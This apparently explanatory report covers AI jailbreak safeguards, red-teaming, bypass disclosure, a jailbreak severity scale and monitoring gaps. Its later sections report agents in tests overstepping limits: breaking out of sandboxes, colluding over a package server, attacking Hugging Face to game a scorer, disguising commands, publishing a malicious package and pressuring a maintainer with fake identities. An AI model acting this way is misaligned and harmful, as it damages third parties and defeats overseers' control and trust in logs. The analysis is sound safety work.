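1. Someone with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon.
2. To get them past the safeguards, that person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate and detailed.
3. Red-teaming shows that such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. Bounties, offline monitoring and hired watchers of online forums and black markets should reveal the ones that do appear, and Anthropic can then usually fix them quickly.
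5. Public jailbreaks of this kind will therefore be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

The last step gives readers a number to hold Anthropic to, which few such documents do. The number is an expectation, and the report doesn't show how Anthropic calculated it. It allows for a good jailbreak being public on 36 to 73 days a year, which at that rate would mean six to 12 days of a 60-day weapons project.

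Whether occasional access is safe depends on how a novice needs to use the model. If they need new advice after every failed experiment, losing access on most days is a serious obstacle. If they can ask several dozen questions in one afternoon and then work from the answers, occasional access may be enough. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but couldn't judge how likely it was. It left such short interactions out of its main analysis for the time being, while arguing that the safeguards reduce that risk too.

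Anthropic also listed other routes, such as an attacker working alone to find a jailbreak, buying one on the black market, abusing a trusted customer's exemption or stealing the model. It judged all of them unlikely. Red-teaming provides little evidence about most of these routes, so the judgement depends on other evidence, such as how customers are vetted and how the model's files are secured.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

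The second step matters because a method that gets past the classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on the science test GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% when they applied two methods that had worked against the old classifiers. A model that scores 49% could still give fairly capable advice.

The scores from the public challenge are weaker evidence. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers earned about 69% of the unguarded model's points. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of lower quality, but concedes that much of it probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

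Anthropic also asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search.

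This is the most relevant kind of evidence because it measures what someone could do with the answers. But the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others degrade answers as much.

### Connecting old tests to a new classifier

Red-teamers in the 2025 tests had attacked earlier classifiers, which were larger and blocked more harmless traffic than the ones Anthropic planned to release. To relate those results to the release candidate, Anthropic ran automated tests on it. The candidate stopped 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. It also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

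Tests that replay recorded attacks can catch a classifier that has become worse. They can't replace human red-teamers, because a recorded attack doesn't change in response to a block. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on these tests alone can lead developers to tune a system to a limited set of cases.

The same caution applies to the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic reports that the model performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as Claude Opus 4.8. The scores are similar because the classifiers detect the tasks and hand them to the older model. This shows only that the classifiers recognise cybersecurity work when nobody is trying to hide it.

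### How the argument had changed by August 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report kept the same basic structure. It included a separate section for the evidence on how often universal jailbreaks had been available and how Anthropic had dealt with them. It also treated the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat.

The next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, revealed that the contractors' chats Anthropic later had to search for misuse had no biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026, as The Next Web recounts. Red-teaming would not have found this gap. Red-teamers attack a model with its classifiers switched on, so their results don't apply where the classifiers are off.

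In the safeguards report, published in the month the gap began, Anthropic promised to inventory its deployed models and check that the classifiers could cover them. It also wrote that it would consider an outage that led to answers to harmful queries somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. The contractors were a limited group and the search found no clearly concerning misuse, so the lapse may have done no harm. But the promised inventory either missed this platform or didn't lead to a fix for eleven months.

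The 2025 argument was about novices, but by the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic thought that Fable 5's underlying model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An obstacle that takes a skilled person 30 or even 100 hours to overcome could stop a lone novice, but a state or a well-funded group could easily pay someone to do the work. The 2025 red-teaming results therefore support a weaker conclusion about the newer models, even if the classifiers are just as hard to beat.

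The August report was also largely Anthropic's assessment of itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one next time. He also noted that the report covers events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which he considered a long delay at the current pace of AI.

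### Government testers

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested Anthropic's classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave their red-teamers direct access to classifier scores. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through, but a tester who can see the score also learns whether a small change brought the request closer to the threshold, and can therefore search for weaknesses much faster.

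Anthropic also found that repeated testing let outside teams learn the system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. During critical phases, it was in touch with the government teams every day. This kind of test is good for finding problems to fix, but less useful for estimating how long an outsider without that much help would take.

Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for red-teaming versions of their system, but the paper's counts don't report the government teams' findings separately. The public therefore knows that government experts tested the safeguards but knows much less about how well the safeguards performed.

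### Safety cases and outside auditors

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each report, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how protections change as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before each move. Before a public release, OpenAI tests its most advanced models with an automated attack system, and outside organisations also test the most capable ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training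 or hold back the release.

OpenAI wants this evidence to develop into safety cases, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For a classifier, the top claim might be that a novice cannot get sustained help with a weapon. Smaller claims would support it, for instance that universal jailbreaks are rare and that the classifier runs on every product. Laying out the argument this way forces someone to check routine claims like coverage as well as the more interesting ones about jailbreaks.

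Safety cases are mainly an ambition for now. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Its initial guidelines cover model training, where the main danger is the model's own conduct rather than misuse by customers.

Outside auditors may soon check some of these claims. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the US government's AI task force in early December 2026 and agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so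 the auditors will start work before the standards are due.

The promise has no legal force, because the underlying accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). When the companies signed the accord in September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits.

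Audits of internal controls could still catch failures that red-teaming misses. An auditor who compared a list of Anthropic's products with a list of where its classifiers ran might have found the contractor gap in a day. The value of these audits will depend largely on what access the auditors get and how independent they can be of a company that hires and pays them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December that addresses these questions for evaluators embedded in AI companies.

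### What to look for in a provider's claim

There is still no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic points out, so two providers can use the same words for very different results. A reader can learn a good deal by looking for these things:

- The version that the testers attacked, and whether the same version now runs on every product and cloud platform.
- The definition of success, including how many questions an attack had to answer and in how much detail.
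- The number of finds alongside the number of queries, hours and skilled participants. "No universal jailbreak found" means little without them.
- Results from automated attacks and from experts outside the bounty programme, which may appear only in a footnote.
- The kind of attacker the provider has in mind. A safeguard that stops a novice may barely slow down a well-funded group.
- A result that would prove the claim wrong, and what the provider has promised to do if it occurs.
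- The name of someone outside the company who has seen the full evidence and is free to criticise it.

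## Responding when a bypass is reported

Testing before release never finds every weakness, so providers also have to respond to bypasses that others find later. In June 2026, one such report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers. The government and Anthropic mainly disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that.

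### From a report to a fix

The provider first tries to reproduce the bypass. A model's answers vary, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the technique doesn't work. If a technique works 5% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Staff also check whether the rules require a block. Fable 5's rules allow some requests for help finding ordinary software flaws, so an apparent bypass may be a permitted use.

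Next, staff give the same task to weaker or rival models that anyone can use. If those models can do it too, the bypass gives an attacker little that wasn't already available. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts and the same material, because finding a flaw is much easier when the model is told which file contains it.

The provider then judges how severe the bypass is. A serious one may justify a crude block within hours, while a minor one can wait for a more precise fix. To make the precise fix, the provider turns the report into training examples and retrains a classifier or adds a new one. It then tests the classifier on the reported technique, on variations of it, and on ordinary traffic to measure how many new false positives the fix causes. Finally, the provider notifies the person who reported the bypass and the users whose requests the fix will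 block. If the bypass is serious, the provider also notifies the government and any other provider whose models may share the weakness.

### Three days after launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

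After the US government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials had described only a narrow bypass, the statement says, and had given no written evidence of it. The fullest public case for the order comes from outside the government, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. It points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people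 could easily get past those safeguards, the newsletter argues, Fable 5 might pose risks that would lead a government to intervene if they came from any other technology.

That argument depends on the bypass being easy and broad. Officials may not have known on 12 June whether it was, which is a reasonable defence of a short pause. That defence weakened as the evidence came in over the next two weeks.

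Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but narrow bypasses are common. In the 2025 public challenge, hundreds of people got one answer past its classifiers. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

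Some outside cybersecurity experts sided with Anthropic and urged the government to lift the ban, according to a 15 June report linked in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Other specialists, including Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), worry more about narrow bypasses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they consider such bypasses dangerous in high-risk fields, although they describe the one in Fable 5 only as "alleged". Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests developers' safeguards.

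### What weaker models could do

As its main evidence, Anthropic compared the model with others and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the order withheld a capability that foreigners could already get from a foreign supplier.

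The comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic describes as relatively simple. A technique that gets simple flaws past a classifier might also work for harder ones. To find out, testers would have to use it to look for flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it does not describe such a test.

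Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company between June and July. Its first statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, while the one on 30 June added the exploit code. Under rules it published soon afterwards, writing exploits is a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block. Anthropic still called the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that the code could do little harm, but by the company's own rules the classifiers should have blocked it.

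### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough to help an attacker.

An attacker who can keep trying may still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Offline monitoring should flag a long run of blocked requests, though. The 99% figure also applies only to the specific technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new variations.

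Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own comparison could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 declines, the new classifier does little to stop an attacker from getting them. The classifier would help more if the technique could also have found harder flaws. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't publish how many more. On the security evidence alone, the classifier doesn't look worth the extra false alarms, but it probably helped to end the suspension.

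CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and CAISI may not publish its own assessment because, according to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, its view supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon had not found a general failure.

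On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Poireault describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic has also committed to giving the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, notifying it of significant jailbreaks, and sharing the resulting fixes so that officials can test them. A new team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

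### Where a researcher can report a bypass

An independent researcher who finds a bypass may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

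Anthropic treats reports differently depending on the field. For biological and chemical weapons, it runs a paid bounty open only to approved researchers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a bypass, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's bounty has similar terms. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme after the suspension. It runs on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

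Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could copy a published technique before the provider fixes the weakness. But an indefinite ban on disclosure is broader than necessary, and it leaves researchers unsure whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret, but letting researchers describe the technique in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other developers.

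Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, since fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique, which took less than three weeks, supports their view, though a single narrow bypass is an easy case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later.

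Companies can warn each other directly. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse to grade each report and notify every affected company at once. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. The tool can help only if AI developers respond to the reports.

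### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades cyber jailbreaks on four axes. It developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
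|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
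| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or remains confidential | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might produce expert-level attacks but work only for someone very good at prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to sort good results from bad ones.

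The four scores add up to a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk, because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. But it can give strange rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A technique that gives slight help with many tasks, takes no effort and is public scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives expert-level help with the same tasks but is difficult and secret scores 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. That order may be right for everyday crime, where the number of attackers matters most, but it is probably wrong if one capable group could use the second technique to shut down a power grid.

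The scale allows for this by letting judgement raise the calculated level, but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: an output severe enough to warrant a response by itself, a weakness with no near-term fix, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes the total risk much worse.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. It came to light in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak rates as severe because the capability gain is large.

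The scores on the other axes depend on the technique. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, its breadth would be zero, and the total might be too low for such a dangerous discovery. Whoever scores it could then use judgement to raise the level, since Anthropic's first reason for doing so covers a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

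Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and uses it to find the same flaw, Log4Shell. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero on capability gain, since much weaker models could do the same. The bypass that led to all users losing access to Fable 5 could therefore be graded only CJS-0, also called "Informational". That may well be the right grade, but Anthropic drafted the scale during and just after its dispute with the government, and the scale incorporates Anthropic's argument in that dispute.

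### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work on it. They object to developers grading reports about their own models, often by rules that nobody outside the company can read. A company that advertises how well its safeguards survived testing has a reason to play down a bypass.

The rule against lowering a level gives only partial protection, because a lenient grader can still give low scores to the components that determine the level. A zero for capability gain ends the process at once. The developer also chooses which other models to test and how thoroughly to test them.

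Published criteria make lenient grading easier to spot. Someone who reports a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 can score it too, and can eventually publish any disagreement with the company's score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Outside graders already exist in a related field. 0DIN, which runs its own bug bounty for AI models, scores hundreds of submissions a month with a system it designed for jailbreaks.

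### A baseline that keeps rising

Because the rating depends on a comparison with other models, it can fall even as attackers become able to do more. If only one model can find a certain kind of flaw in January, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability gets a high score. If three rivals have caught up by July, the same jailbreak scores close to zero.

The lower rating is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, because an urgent fix to one model protects few people if attackers can switch to another. But the ratings then cannot measure the total danger. Log4Shell is a reassuring example because defenders now know about the flaw and their scanners find it. When a new attack capability spreads before defenders have adapted, capability gain falls in the same way, even though the danger has grown. A developer could show the difference by publishing what the jailbroken model can do in absolute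 terms, along with the date of the comparison and the models used.

Rivals with weak safeguards could also lower everyone's severity scores for jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, measured what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a jailbroken rival counts as an available tool, a bypass of Fable 5 looks less serious because Grok is easy to break, and every developer has less reason to fix its own model. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", without specifying whether those include jailbroken models. That question didn't arise in June because Anthropic found that other models could find the Amazon flaws without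 any bypass.

### Later versions and adoption

Security teams have rated software flaws on a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC is a series of questions that a team answers to decide how urgently to act. Both address a weakness of CVSS, whose base score measures how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone will use it. Anthropic's scale partly covers likelihood of use by including ease of weaponisation and discoverability, but it combines these with potential damage in one number.

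The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Support from an industry group makes a common standard more likely, but the system is still a proposal, and the companies using it would be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

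No government appears to have adopted either version. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such tests can show how dangerous a model could be, but not how serious a particular bypass of its safeguards is. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the White House is not releasing the framework publicly, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft doesn't propose a level at which a government should restrict a model, so even a shared rating would not have settled whether to suspend Fable 5.

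## What the provider's safeguards do not cover

A jailbreak gets past a classifier that should have caught it. Much other harm gets through because the blocking rules don't cover it or because someone has turned the classifier off for that traffic. The cause of each gap determines who can notice the harm and who can stop it.

### Harms that the blocking rules leave out

Scams that involve no malware fall outside Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, so Anthropic may catch them only afterwards, under its usage policy. In September 2026, Anthropic caught a group automating scams with Claude Code. The group had violated the policy from the start, but it was already operating when self-assessment flagged it.

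There is a reasonable case for not blocking scam messages in real time. A message that wins a stranger's trust looks much like any other friendly message until someone asks for money, so a classifier strict enough to stop it would also interrupt people writing to dates and customers. The harm also builds up victim by victim, so late enforcement still prevents much of it, which isn't true of a biological weapon. But late enforcement doesn't protect the early victims. A hypothetical group that defrauds four people a day and keeps its account for two weeks would have 56 victims before anyone acts.

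Anthropic does not try to stop techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it doesn't consider them a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own prompts anyway. A deployer's prompt may be more sensitive, though. If the cooking app's system prompt contains a supplier's confidential prices, the cyber classifiers will not stop users from extracting them.

### Facts that are not in the text

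Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 because a classifier cannot determine who authorised it. Without a block, the model has to guess whether the work is authorised, and it can harm a real target, as in one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.7 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and a configuration mistake had given the model internet access. The model found the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

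In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that the model correctly identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The prompt did not state which systems were in scope. The people who built the exercise knew that nobody had authorised an attack on this company, but this was not in the transcript. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

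That result suggests an easy precaution. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, as it did here, the model has a reason to doubt whatever it finds.

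The provider also sees little of what an agent's actions do, because it receives only the command and whatever text comes back. A command that deletes a database table may return one line reporting success, whether the table held test data or a company's orders. In another of the July incidents, Anthropic's offline monitor reacted only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the commands or their results, and Anthropic suggests this may be because the transcript alone gives little sign of harm. The victims may not notice either. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity.

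### Work divided among providers

The Chinese influence operator in OpenAI's February 2026 report used models from more than one company, so no single provider's traffic contained the whole operation. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts as a risk that is hard to recognise from a single exchange. Its planned Private Safety Processing will compare related exchanges, but no provider's monitoring can compare its own exchanges with those sent to another company.

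Agents may also start dividing work among themselves without a person arranging it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in a July 2026 test left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused the accounts it had left behind. The test included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI doesn't report that one company's agents picked up the other's notes, but posting them on a public page wouldn't prevent that.

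Sharing intelligence between providers helps only after one of them has recognised a problem. If each company sees a fragment of the activity too small to look suspicious, none of them has anything to share, and the first to notice may be whoever runs the site where the fragments come together. No provider appears to have announced monitoring for this across companies.

### A harmless task and a harmful method

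On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet during a training run. The task was unintentionally impossible because it referred to files on Google Drive, and OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to break into the internal server that supplied its software packages and use it to reach the internet, but the attempt failed.

OpenAI's technical report on the later Hugging Face incident describes this and a similar case in which the agent succeeded. That agent had to put a particular time stamp on a post on a practice social network, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine and used that to change the time stamp. The training process rewarded it for finishing, which makes the same behaviour more likely.

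A classifier that detects dangerous subjects would have flagged neither request. Anthropic has since tested how readily its models do such things in ordinary programming work. It simulated tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Claude Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures don't show how often it happens in everyday use, because an automated auditor built the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour.

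Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of single steps.

### Three disclosures from the summer of 2026

The best-known cases of agents exceeding their instructions all came from cybersecurity tests in which the testers had switched off the providers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. These cases show what happened in settings where no classifier was running, not that a deployed classifier failed.

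The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but they used the package server to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, puts the number of agents communicating this way at roughly 1,200. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

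METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They could already produce correct answers by a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the break-in did not help them.

OpenAI's network isolation and general security monitoring were on throughout. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the package server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. A better classifier would not have corrected the June decision, because staff already had the warning.

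The records also had to be read with care. METR found that agents had disguised some commands as different ones in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded commands that did something other than what they appeared to do.

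Anthropic's incidents began with exercises from a single outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 old transcripts and found the first three incidents, but missed a fourth from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

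Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated in its reasoning. When Anthropic later reran the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and regrets inferring so much from it.

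The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a test of seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

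| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Claude incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Monitoring during the runs | General security alerts | Mostly a review of samples afterwards | General security alerts |
| What revealed the activity | An alert on 19 July | A search of old transcripts | An alert about data leaving the system |

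### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

Anthropic tested this by running several monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Likely missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it, thanks to the model's own remarks |

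The first row overstates how well the classifiers worked. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on instructions that openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from the authorised exercise, before the models reached the internet. The classifiers detected hacking and would have stopped it whether or not it was authorised.

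The provider's classifiers give some protection to a deployer whose agent starts hacking during an innocent job, because the commands themselves can trigger a classifier, but they don't protect against an agent that cancels the wrong groceries.

Auto mode addresses the problem more directly, since it is meant to stop agents from taking dangerous actions that the user did not intend. It did badly on the internal model partly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions told it to allow. The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50% after Anthropic removed it. For the internal model, however, only the reasoning revealed the harm. A provider therefore has grounds to run the monitor both with and without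 the reasoning.

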